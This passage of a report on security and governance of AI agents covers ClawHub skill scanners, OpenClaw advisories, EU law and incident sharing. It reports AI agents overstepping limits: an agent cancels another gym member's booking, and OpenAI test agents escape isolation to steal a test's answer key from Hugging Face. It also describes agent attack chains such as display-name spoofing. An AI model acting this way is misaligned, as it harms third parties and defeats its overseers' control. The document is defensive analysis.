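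If a reviewer needs ten minutes to read a skill, reading as many skills as the registry gained in 91 days would take about 5,300 hours, or ten people working full time for the whole period. About 41% of the listings also had more than one version, so reviewers would have to read many skills again. Two people could have read the most popular tenth of skills in the same period, which would have covered 47% of downloads, but the remaining downloads would still be of skills that nobody had checked.

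Xiong and Zhang also tested whether a registry could rely on simpler signals. They checked whether seven features, such as downloads, stars and the number of files, were associated with a skill still being listed later. None of the associations held across the different periods and age groups. In March, the skills that stayed had fewer downloads than the ones that disappeared, but in June they had more. Skills can disappear for reasons unrelated to safety, so this wasn't a test of safety, but it is a good reason not to base a permanent trust score on popularity during a boom.

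### What stars and privileges can't show

In June, 77.86% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of the 64,324 skills they could read for signs of twelve kinds of privileged access, such as reading files, using passwords or running commands. They found at least one kind in 85.06% of these skills and four or more in about a quarter. They found signs of running shell commands in 58% and of network access in 57%.

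These figures are worrying together, but neither measures malice. Users may read a skill carefully before installing it and leave no star or comment, or they may star it without reading it. The search for privileges mostly matched patterns in the text and counted a web address as a sign of network access. The pharmacy's ordering skill would match because it has to contact the wholesaler, and yahoofinance would match because its file contained links to the malware. Reviewers can therefore use a match to decide what to read first, but not to determine whether a skill is malicious.

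Users left almost no public feedback on any skills, and they didn't ignore the riskiest ones in particular. About 84% of the skills without feedback had signs of privileged access, almost the same share as for all skills, and skills with comments had slightly more such signs on average.

Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found over 300 malicious skills on registries such as ClawHub. In late June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more, including two that delivered programs for stealing data from Macs. Even several hundred would be a small share of the listings, but a single malicious skill can harm anyone who installs it.

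### Three scanners and two human readers

ClawHub listings include the results of three automated scanners. One uses a language model to read the skill, another searches the files for suspicious patterns, and the third, VirusTotal, combines the verdicts of many companies' malware detectors. All three gave usable verdicts on 61,990 of the June listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446.

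ClawHub can't decide which skills to hold back just by counting scanner flags. If it held back every skill that any scanner flagged, it would block 39% of the listings, and checking them at ten minutes each would take about 4,000 hours. If it waited for all three scanners to agree, it would act on fewer than 1%. The "suspicious" label also helps little, since the language-model scanner applied it to 22,862 skills and called only one malicious.

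To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang selected 180 skills, 80 that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two people with five and seven years of experience in software security judged every skill independently, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills and cleared 111. A flag meant that a person should look into a definite concern, for example about privacy or money, not necessarily that the author was malicious.

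Xiong and Zhang deliberately included rare combinations of scanner results in the sample, so they weighted each skill by how many similar skills it represented. Sensitivity is the share of skills flagged by the human readers that a scanner also flagged. Precision is the share of a scanner's flags that the readers agreed with.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 67.40% |
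| Pattern search | 21.67% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 50.74% |

The best scanner missed almost four in ten of the skills that the readers flagged, and about a third of its own flags were false alarms. The readers also flagged 24% of the skills that none of the three scanners had flagged, so a clean result from all three is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

These rates may not apply to the registry as a whole. To ensure that the scanners and the readers had judged exactly the same files, Xiong and Zhang accepted a skill only if its latest version matched a public archive that ended on 20 March. This excluded everything published or updated since then, including more than half of the June listings, and left a pool of only 276 skills, from which they drew the 180. The scanners' true sensitivity could be lower if attackers later learned to hide from them, or higher if the scanners improved.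 The test is good evidence that these scanners make many mistakes, but not of how many dangerous skills ClawHub contains.

Scanners that only read files can also miss what a skill does when it runs, and better reading can't fully fix this. ClawHub's *Audit OpenClaw Security* (2026), the results page for one skill that passed, includes a notice that the registry's scan does not run the skill. Such a scan can detect a link to an outside program, but not what that program does. A check at publication can also miss later changes to the skill or to anything it downloads.

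### The 470 advisories

While the registry was filling up, security researchers were searching OpenClaw's own code. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 security advisories (notices that describe a flaw), which came in three waves between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

| Period | Advisories | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 |
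| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 |

The second wave came while the maintainers were still merging fixes from the first. The third was the largest only because it lasted much longer. The first wave may have been less organized than Suwansathit and colleagues suggest when they call it a coordinated audit. Aisle, the largest single source, reported 15 of that wave's 73 flaws, so the other 58 came from at least five other sources.

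Less than half of the reports OpenClaw received became published advisories. Steinberger, writing for OpenClaw in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, counts 1,309 reports from 10 January to 30 April. The project published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Reports marked "critical" were invalid even more often, in 95 of 109 cases. Someone still had to read every report, and Steinberger writes that this had been an annoyance five times a year, but "fifteen times a day breaks the process."

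The maintainers responded by publishing a trust model that explains which behaviour is intended, so that they could quickly reject reports such as "plugins execute code". This is a sensible way to save reviewers' time, much like curl's stricter definition of a vulnerability. But it means the 746 rejections partly reflect the maintainers' own view of what OpenClaw should protect against. OpenClaw is designed to follow the skills its user installs, so a malicious skill can do serious harm without exploiting any flaw in OpenClaw's code.

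### Poor design or a working disclosure process?

The causes of OpenClaw's flaws are better evidence of whether it was badly designed than the number of advisories, 470 in eleven weeks. People search popular software more thoroughly, which raises the count, and Steinberger describes each published flaw in OpenClaw as a career trophy for whoever finds it.

Thirteen advisories came from the same mistake. A user can give OpenClaw a list of people whose messages it should obey. In several messaging apps, the developers let the agent identify those people by a display name or username, which other people can take. In Nextcloud Talk, for example, a stranger could change their display name to "alice" and give orders to an agent set to obey Alice. OpenClaw connected to each app through separate code, with no shared check of a sender's identity, so developers repeated the mistake across apps.

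The Telegram connection had a passing test for this behaviour, because the developers had intended people to get access by username. To fix the flaw, the maintainers reversed the test so that it would fail if a username was enough, and wrote a tool that replaced the usernames in people's existing settings with permanent account numbers. A fork made before the fix would have inherited both the flaw and a passing test that made it look correct.

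OpenClaw did not check the settings for its sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent can run commands, so an attacker who could alter the settings could give the agent a way out. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, so most of the protection that users might have expected from a sandbox had not been written yet.

Other flaws became serious only in combination. An attacker could get the agent to connect to the wrong server and reveal its access token. With the token, the attacker could change the list of approved commands and then run almost anything on the user's computer. The maintainers fixed all three steps. Suwansathit and colleagues think each underlying assumption was reasonable by itself, which fits Rasmussen's account of people who each give up a little safety without seeing the combined effect.

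The case for the more favourable reading is that the project kept finding and repairing its mistakes. The average number of advisories per day fell by more than half after February, and Steinberger says fewer reports were arriving by the end of April. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* 2026) examined 180 concrete security concerns among the project's GitHub issues, and the maintainers had closed 137 of them. Closed issues aren't always fixed, but a project that ignored security would probably have left more of them open.

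OpenClaw's release process also improved. Steinberger used to release new versions alone. By the time of his post, a second person took part, each release had to pass scripted checks, and automated tests ran the agent on every pull request. Most of the maintainers had day jobs, but large companies had started to help. Tencent provided full-time maintainers, Nvidia gave engineering time, and OpenAI supplied free use of its models and a tool for finding flaws. As with OpenSSL after Heartbleed, much of the help came once the project was too widely used to ignore, so a small project with the same flaws would be unlikely to get it.

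In September 2026 the project announced the results of an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed flaws, two of them high-severity and none critical, and says the project had fixed all those it could act on. Advisories up to April had listed seven critical and 47 high-severity flaws in just the gateway that connects OpenClaw's parts. The two counts come from different searches, so they don't measure the improvement precisely. The audit was part of a programme run by OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, but an outside firm with a reputation to protect checked the findings. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme's first week, in which the firm's engineers opened 64 pull requests across 19 projects, sending fixes as well as reports, as Aisle did for curl.

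Some of the September flaws closely resemble the display-name mistake. The auditors found that OpenClaw sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, and that it could check permission for one action and then carry out another. So both readings are largely right. OpenClaw became popular with a poor security design, and a public process then removed many of its worst flaws without fully replacing the design. Neither the advisories nor the audit can show how many users were harmed in the meantime, or how many still run an old version.

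OpenClaw's defaults remain a weakness. In a February study, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objects in a post that the researchers had disabled guardrails, allowed broad shell access and used no sandbox, which gave a misleading picture of what users get. His objection is fair about the guardrails. But in the same post he advises groups and companies to turn sandboxing on, and version 2.0, released at the end of August, still left it off by default.

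### How ClawHub changed its rules

ClawHub could refuse to list a skill, but OpenClaw's maintainers had no such power over people's private copies. In June, the firm Manifold Security found 23 ClawHub listings whose names began with "@OpenClaw/" or "@ClawHub/" although neither project had published them. According to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a Chinese news report, there was no evidence of malicious code, but users could easily have mistaken the listings for official ones. ClawHub tightened its naming rules on 17 June, the day of the disclosure, and had removed all 23 listings by 19 June. It also set up a way for owners to claim names based on their brands.

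A naming rule is easy to enforce because a computer can check who owns a name. Judging what a skill does takes much more work. In the month before Steinberger's post, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. About 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious. False alarms were also common in the scanner test. Each one takes time that a moderator could have spent on a harmful skill and gives authors and users a reason to ignore the next warning.

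Outsiders also became less able to help with review. While Xiong and Zhang were doing their study, the public archive of skill files became inaccessible and ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments. ClawHub may have had good reasons, but users could no longer read each other's warnings on a skill's page, and researchers lost a simple way to compare old and new versions. Steinberger himself says, "You do not secure marketplaces once." If he is right, people inside and outside the project will need to keep watching the registry.

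### How users protected themselves

Akhond and colleagues searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July 2026 and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. That is fewer than one in 150, though their method may have missed some. In one post, an agent sent messages on Discord and Instagram without its owner's permission. In another, an agent kept retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. The researchers did not verify these reports, and people are more likely to post about bad experiences, so the posts can't show how often agents fail.

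The replies are a better source on how users tried to stay safe. Akhond and colleagues found 543 practical suggestions in them, which they sorted into seven groups.

| What users recommended | Share of suggestions | What the pharmacy team could do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit what the agent may access | 27% | Give it an account that can draft orders but not pay for them |
| Isolate it from the rest of the computer | 17% | Run it on a separate machine without patient records |
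| Keep logs and monitor it | 14% | Record every order and the message that led to it |
| Distrust skills from strangers | 12% | Write the ordering skill themselves |
| Protect passwords and keys | 10% | Keep the wholesaler's password out of files the agent can read |
| Require human approval | 10% | Have the pharmacist confirm each order |
| Restrict network access | 10% | Block connections from the open internet |

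This is sound advice, and people gave it without being told to, which fits the idea that people will work to protect themselves from dangers they understand. Some users described their own habits, such as approving each change before the agent makes it, but most of the suggestions were advice to others. The study doesn't show how many readers followed the advice, or kept following it once the approvals became tedious.

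Akhond and colleagues conclude that users often make up for safeguards that the software lacks or implements poorly. This wastes effort, since thousands of people must each learn and set up what the maintainers could have built in once. It also works worst for beginners, who may not know that they need a separate machine or where to find advice.

Self-protection is even less reliable when the agent harms somebody else. *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes tests by Aikido, which sells security software. An OpenClaw agent got around a gym's seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs, and in two of them it cancelled another member's booking. Ten runs of one task can't establish how common such behaviour is. But a user who checked only the result would see a confirmed booking and might think the agent had done well,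 while the other member wouldn't know an agent was responsible.

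## What could hold small AI developers to a standard?

The gym member who lost a booking to somebody else's agent could not make the agent's owner more careful. Anyone who wants to make a developer more careful must be able to find them and withhold something they want.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Registry rules | Anyone who wants a listing | The listing and the users it brings |
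| Buyers | Developers who sell to businesses or public bodies | The contract |
| Insurers | Developers who need cover, often because a buyer asks for it | Cover, or an affordable premium |
| Funding for shared safety work | Developers who want the help | The help |
| Liability | Developers whom an injured person can identify and who have money | Damages and legal costs |
| Law | Developers above a size threshold or in a regulated use | Fines, or the right to sell |

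### What a registry can ask for

PyPI got most active publishers to use two-factor login by refusing uploads without it, and a model registry could require a short safety statement in the same way. Publishers would say which file they tested, what they tested it for and what went wrong. The pharmacy programmer could write that in half an hour. If she hadn't already run the before-and-after refusal test, it would take her another hour or two.

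Hugging Face could require statements only from the roughly 44,000 repositories that get nearly all of its downloads, which would exempt weekend experiments. Spending ten minutes on each statement would take about 7,300 hours, or a year's work for four people. Hugging Face could afford that. Nvidia, the chip maker, has agreed to buy it for $12.9 billion, according to a TechCrunch report cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026). But Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models, so it has a reason to keep uploading easy.

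Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which the registry would automatically check whether a repository has any legal documentation it needs, much as GitHub warns developers about vulnerable dependencies. It could also offer templates and an AI model to help fill them in. This would save honest developers time, but an AI model can also write a convincing account of a test that nobody ran. The registry would therefore also need to collect the test questions and answers and spot-check some of them.

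A developer who dislikes a registry's rules can open a new account, use another registry or share the file directly, but most developers who want users will stay. The rules would therefore reduce carelessness more than deliberate misuse, because someone looking for a dangerous model will follow it elsewhere.

### Buyers, insurers and lawsuits

A chain of forty pharmacies could refuse to sign a contract until it saw the team's test results. The team would spend perhaps a few days answering questions about data, access and past failures, which is a lot for three people but worth it for forty customers. The team could also avoid this work by selling to small pharmacies that don't know what to ask. A professional association could help those pharmacies by writing a shared list of questions. None of this would affect the person who wrote the free ordering skill, because that person has no buyers.

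EU law gives some buyers extra support. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, requires a company that provides a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

Insurers can also require safety practices, as some do with flight training for homebuilt aircraft. But an insurer needs a record of past harms to know which AI practices lower its costs, and small developers seldom keep one. Some insurers may prefer not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policies for the industry, to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. An exclusion leaves less money for an injured customer without making the pharmacy team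 test anything.

Liability should in theory fix the adoption inequality by raising q, because a court can make the team pay for harm to strangers. In the earlier example, a ten-hour check of the ordering skill prevented 100 hours of expected harm, of which the team bore 5%. Suppose a court would hold the team fully responsible, but only one injured customer in five would trace the harm to the assistant, and the company could pay only half of a typical claim. Then q would be about 10%, and the check would take the team 10 hours and save it about 10. An insurer that paid the claims in full would face an expected loss of 20 hours, so it would have good reason to insist on the check. Liability therefore works better when the team must also carry insurance.

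The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024) will make claims easier. Member states have to apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to show that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was negligent. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The pharmacy team sells its product, so it could be liable for a fault that began with a volunteer, even though the volunteer isn't liable.

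The team would need some legal advice and probably insurance before launch. It could avoid most of the legal threat by keeping little money in the company, and an anonymous publisher can avoid nearly all of it.

### Paying for shared safety work

Funding is the only one of these levers that makes a safety practice cheaper to adopt, rather than expensive to skip. If pharmacists and programmers needed 400 hours to write and check a good set of test questions about medicines, few small teams would produce one. If 200 teams used the same set, the work would average two hours per team. Open-source developers got fuzz testing and hardware login keys in much this way.

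Some of this work already exists for AI. Guardian, a commercial scanner, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of models through a link with Hugging Face, according to *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The report calls for such tools to stay affordable for critical public infrastructure.

Each EU member state must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox, in which companies test AI products under an authority's supervision before selling them. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that the deadline has moved back a year, to August 2027. A place in a sandbox could give the pharmacy team expert review that it couldn't buy, but it would take weeks of preparation, and teams that don't care about safety are unlikely to apply. Shared tools reach those teams only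 if the tools are on by default in software the teams already use.

### Which small developers the EU AI Act covers

Small teams are mostly exempt from the AI Act duties that depend on how much computing a developer used, but not from those that depend on what the product does.

The computing rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. By the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model has to document it for the authorities and downstream developers, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

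Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, they only have to document the change. Suppose the lab trained the pharmacy team's model on 36 trillion tokens. The programmer has four thousand messages of about 200 tokens each and trains on them three times, for a total of 2.4 million tokens. For a model of a given size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so she would need about 12 trillion tokens, five million times as many, to reach the limit.

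If she doesn't know how much compute the lab used, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The lower limit would still allow her to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 700 billion tokens. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

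Labs that release open models also get an exemption. A lab needs only the copyright policy and the training-data summary if it releases the model under a free and open licence, doesn't make money from it, and publishes the weights, architecture and instructions for use. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It is reasonable for a volunteer group, but it means the lab doesn't have to write the documentation for downstream developers, which the pharmacy team would most like to read.

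The other rules follow the use, so being small or open-source is much less protection.

| Rule | Applies from | Does it cover the pharmacy team? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Yes, if it sells in the EU |
| No systems for making sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | It makes a text assistant, so probably not in practice |
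| High-risk duties for uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 | No |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Possibly, if the assistant checks whether medicines are safe together |

Both high-risk deadlines are later than in the original Act. According to the National Law Review, the original deadline for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit was 2 August 2026, so the extension came days before it.

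Telling customers that they are writing to an AI takes one sentence. The duties for high-risk AI systems are far heavier and include technical documentation, risk management and a quality control system. ACT, a trade group for small technology companies, repeats its members' complaint that these duties were disproportionate in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). The European Union's amendments partly addressed this complaint by letting small companies use a simplified documentation form and a simpler quality control system, but these companies must still achieve the same level of protection.

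The fines are also smaller than the headline figures. For breaking most of these rules, the maximum for a small company is €15 million or 3% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. If the pharmacy team turned over €200,000 a year, its maximum fine would be €6,000, and an order to stop selling would hurt it much more than that.

The easiest way around the high-risk rules is to describe the product modestly. The team could call its assistant a tool for drafting replies, while customers went on asking it about medicines. An upstream developer can avoid its obligations even more simply. If someone turns its AI system into a high-risk one, it normally has to help with documents, known failures and access for testing, but not if it clearly said beforehand that nobody should use the system that way.

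The ban on sexual images is probably the rule that small open-source developers will notice most. It covers systems built to make such images and systems that foreseeably make them with little modification and lack reasonable safeguards. The regulation's introduction lists refusal training and filtered training data as examples of safeguards. It also says that the corrections regulators expect should take into account how the developer released the system, including whether it was open source. How much an open-source developer must correct is still open to dispute, because the developer can't change copies that other people have downloaded. The ban on supplying these systems applies only to commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an image model may fall outside it. Someone who uses the model to make such images may still break the criminal law.

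### What developers write about the Act

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched every public Hugging Face repository created by 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers, for mentions of the Act. Two of them read each match and removed the false ones. Of more than 4.2 million repository cards, 1,394 mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000.

Most of the mentions were short statements about compliance or responsibility. Some owners said that their model complied, often without explaining how, and others told users in the EU that they were responsible for obeying the law. One owner argued that the Act didn't apply because the model had used fewer than 10²³ operations, although that figure comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act.

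The study shows that the EU AI Act has had little visible effect on what people write in their model cards, but this doesn't measure compliance. Most repositories on Hugging Face probably have no duty to mention the Act, since they contain small models, quantized copies or light modifications. A lab can also comply without naming the Act, by publishing the training-data summary and the copyright policy. And a developer can write "this model complies with the EU AI Act" without complying. To measure compliance, someone would have to identify which repositories have a duty and then look for the required documents.

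Other users did little to police the statements. They reported 15 possible violations in discussions, and one person started ten of those discussions. In three of the ten, other people called that person's posts spam.

### Cybersecurity law and the American thresholds

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers software that people sell, so it may apply to the pharmacy team sooner than the high-risk rules. The team would count as a manufacturer if pharmacies installed its software. As adopted, the law requires manufacturers, from 11 September 2026, to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess security risks and fix flaws for as long as they support the product. Regulators can't fine a small company for missing the 24-hour deadline.

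One of the 2027 duties requires a manufacturer that finds a security flaw in a component, including an open-source one, to tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written. This would help with the problem the team met earlier, because the programmer could no longer repair her own copy without telling the maintainer. The duty covers only security flaws, so it wouldn't apply to an ordering skill that asks for 400 boxes by mistake.

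The Act doesn't cover volunteers who don't make money from their code. It has a separate category for open-source stewards, which are organizations, such as foundations, that give long-term support to projects that companies use commercially. A steward must have a written security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine it. The foundation that Steinberger announced for OpenClaw might well qualify as a steward. This division of responsibility is sensible because it puts most of the work on the companies that earn money from the code. The pharmacy team could avoid some of that work by running everything on its own servers, since the Act mainly covers products that customers install or connect.

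California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at much larger developers. As enacted, it requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical incidents. Developers above that threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The pharmacy team's fine-tuning uses about a billionth of the compute threshold. The law is less clear about a small team that fine-tunes an open-weight model already above 10²⁶, because the count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. But its civil penalties apply only to the companies above the revenue threshold.

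The US federal bills also concern the most advanced AI, and none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. One discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is too early to say whether that would cover someone who only modified the model.

### Releasing models in tiers

If nobody can supervise the people who modify a model, the only chance to control it is before release. Özcan and colleagues propose that labs decide how openly to share each model based on how safe they can show it to be.

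Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, the lab would let only approved researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with patients' data. Other people could use the model in a closed environment without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier. Government AI safety institutes would help set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology.

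The proposal would place no burden on the pharmacy team as long as its model stayed in the open tier. If the team wanted a restricted model, it would have to prove who it was and why it needed the model, and access would probably go to a university instead.

One careless or disloyal researcher with approved access can release the weights to everybody. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted it publicly within about a week. If 1,000 people have copies and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking one, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. A closed environment is safer, but it rules out research that needs the weights.

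The scheme also depends on labs that haven't agreed to it. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons and kept it on its own servers, while DeepSeek let anyone download R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the weapons risk, but the example shows that one lab's caution can achieve little. This is the unilateralist's curse again, with labs in place of volunteers. Another lab may soon offer a similar model openly, so a small developer can avoid the restricted tier without breaking a rule.

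### An industry plan for sharing incidents

In late July 2026, Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and open-source organizations that build shared security tools. More than 120 organizations had joined by August, among them Microsoft, Hugging Face and OpenClaw. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance about a month after its launch, as Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* reports. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) explains that the alliance wants organizations to secure the whole agent, including its identity, permissions and means of recovery, instead of relying on the model alone.

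The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) is a draft proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a confidential system in which members would report incidents and near misses. A neutral group would look for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. The draft is a request for comments and has not been adopted as a standard.

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report whenever an AI system got into somebody else's system without permission or exposed confidential information. They would send a first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. Members would have to report accidents too, because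 "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

SAFE is modeled on a NASA system that lets pilots report their mistakes confidentially. Pilots have a strong reason to use it, since a prompt report usually protects them from a penalty for an unintentional violation. Axios points out that SAFE has no such legal protection. A company with lawyers may decide to report anyway, but a team of three might reasonably fear that its report would end up in a lawsuit. The team would also have to keep detailed logs and write up to three reports while repairing the fault. It could avoid all of this by not joining and still use whatever advice SAFE publishes, which is probably how SAFE would help most small developers.

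Many members have money at stake in the alliance's position on open models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs open models, Hugging Face distributes the models, and companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says that open models extend rivalry "beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services." Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic, one of them, didn't sign a July letter in favour of open-weight models, although OpenAI and Google did. These interests are a reason to check both sides' arguments, but they don't make the arguments wrong.

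### Should a few companies keep the most capable models?

People who want to keep the strongest models inside a few companies can cite most of the difficulties in this section in support. An inspector can visit five companies but not half a million developers. A company keeps control of a model that stays on its own servers. It is also easy to locate and has enough money to be worth suing. When fewer companies can release a dangerous model, it's less likely that one of them will underestimate the danger and release it.

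This arrangement would barely affect the pharmacy team's daily work, since the team could rent a closed model or use a weaker open one. But the team would depend on the company's prices and rules, and would lose access to a version it had tested if the company withdrew it. A developer could avoid the arrangement by using an open model from a lab outside it. Open models are only months behind, so restrictions by a few companies would work only for a while unless the other labs joined them.

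The opposing argument is that concentration leaves outsiders unable to check the companies or defend themselves. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* warns of single points of failure, where many organizations rely on a few closed systems they can't inspect. Its best example is from July 2026, when Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 actions by an intruder. Closed AI tools refused to help because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

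The example comes from a company that wants to sell more chips, but it has some independent support. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenAI-HuggingFace* that similar safeguards kept them from consistently using the latest closed models to study the same break-in. A closed lab could partly fix this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted model, but approval would have to be quick, because someone with an intruder in their network can't wait a week. Attackers can use open models too, as the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 showed.

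### The July 2026 break-in

The intruder at Hugging Face was a group of OpenAI's own agents, which OpenAI was testing for hacking skill. Slocum and colleagues divide what followed into four steps. First, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through a server that supplied software packages, and left test files on it. Other agents saw the files and began leaving requests for help. Some then posted attacks that worked. Finally, an agent used one of these to escape OpenAI's systems and reach the answer key on Hugging Face's servers.

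In August, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had communicated on this improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, and they kept probing Hugging Face after they had the answers. According to Slocum and colleagues, METR also considered less purposeful explanations, such as a tendency to explore whatever the agents could reach.

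HotHardware reports that OpenAI admitted responsibility in late July and that the case led to an FBI alert. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The incident shows that even a large lab doesn't reliably contain its systems. OpenAI had specialist staff, far more money than any small developer and strong reasons to avoid public embarrassment, but its agents still got out and harmed another organization. Slocum and colleagues found that standard tests don't measure most of the behaviours involved, so running more of them might not have helped. Several steps also looked fairly minor by themselves, as with the layers of protection that Rasmussen described.

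But one break-in doesn't show whether large labs or small developers are safer. As with cave diving, a comparison needs a count of total activity as well as failures. Suppose labs had one serious escape in 10,000 large tests, while small developers had ten in a million uses. The labs' escape rate per run would be ten times higher, even though small developers had ten times as many escapes. Nobody has published both counts for either group.

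Small teams and large labs also run different systems. Few small teams could afford to run 1,200 agents at once, and OpenAI was deliberately testing how well its agents could attack. A small team has less to contain, but it would probably do a worse job of containing the same agents. Open models may soon let small teams run such agents, so OpenAI's failure offers little reassurance about small teams either.

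Incidents at small developers may also be less likely to be detected and investigated. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and had the staff to investigate, OpenAI had records of what its agents did, and METR could study them. If the pharmacy team's agent had got into a wholesaler's computer, there might have been no log, investigation or news story. SAFE could eventually make such incidents easier to count, but only if small developers report them and somebody also counts the agents that ran without trouble.
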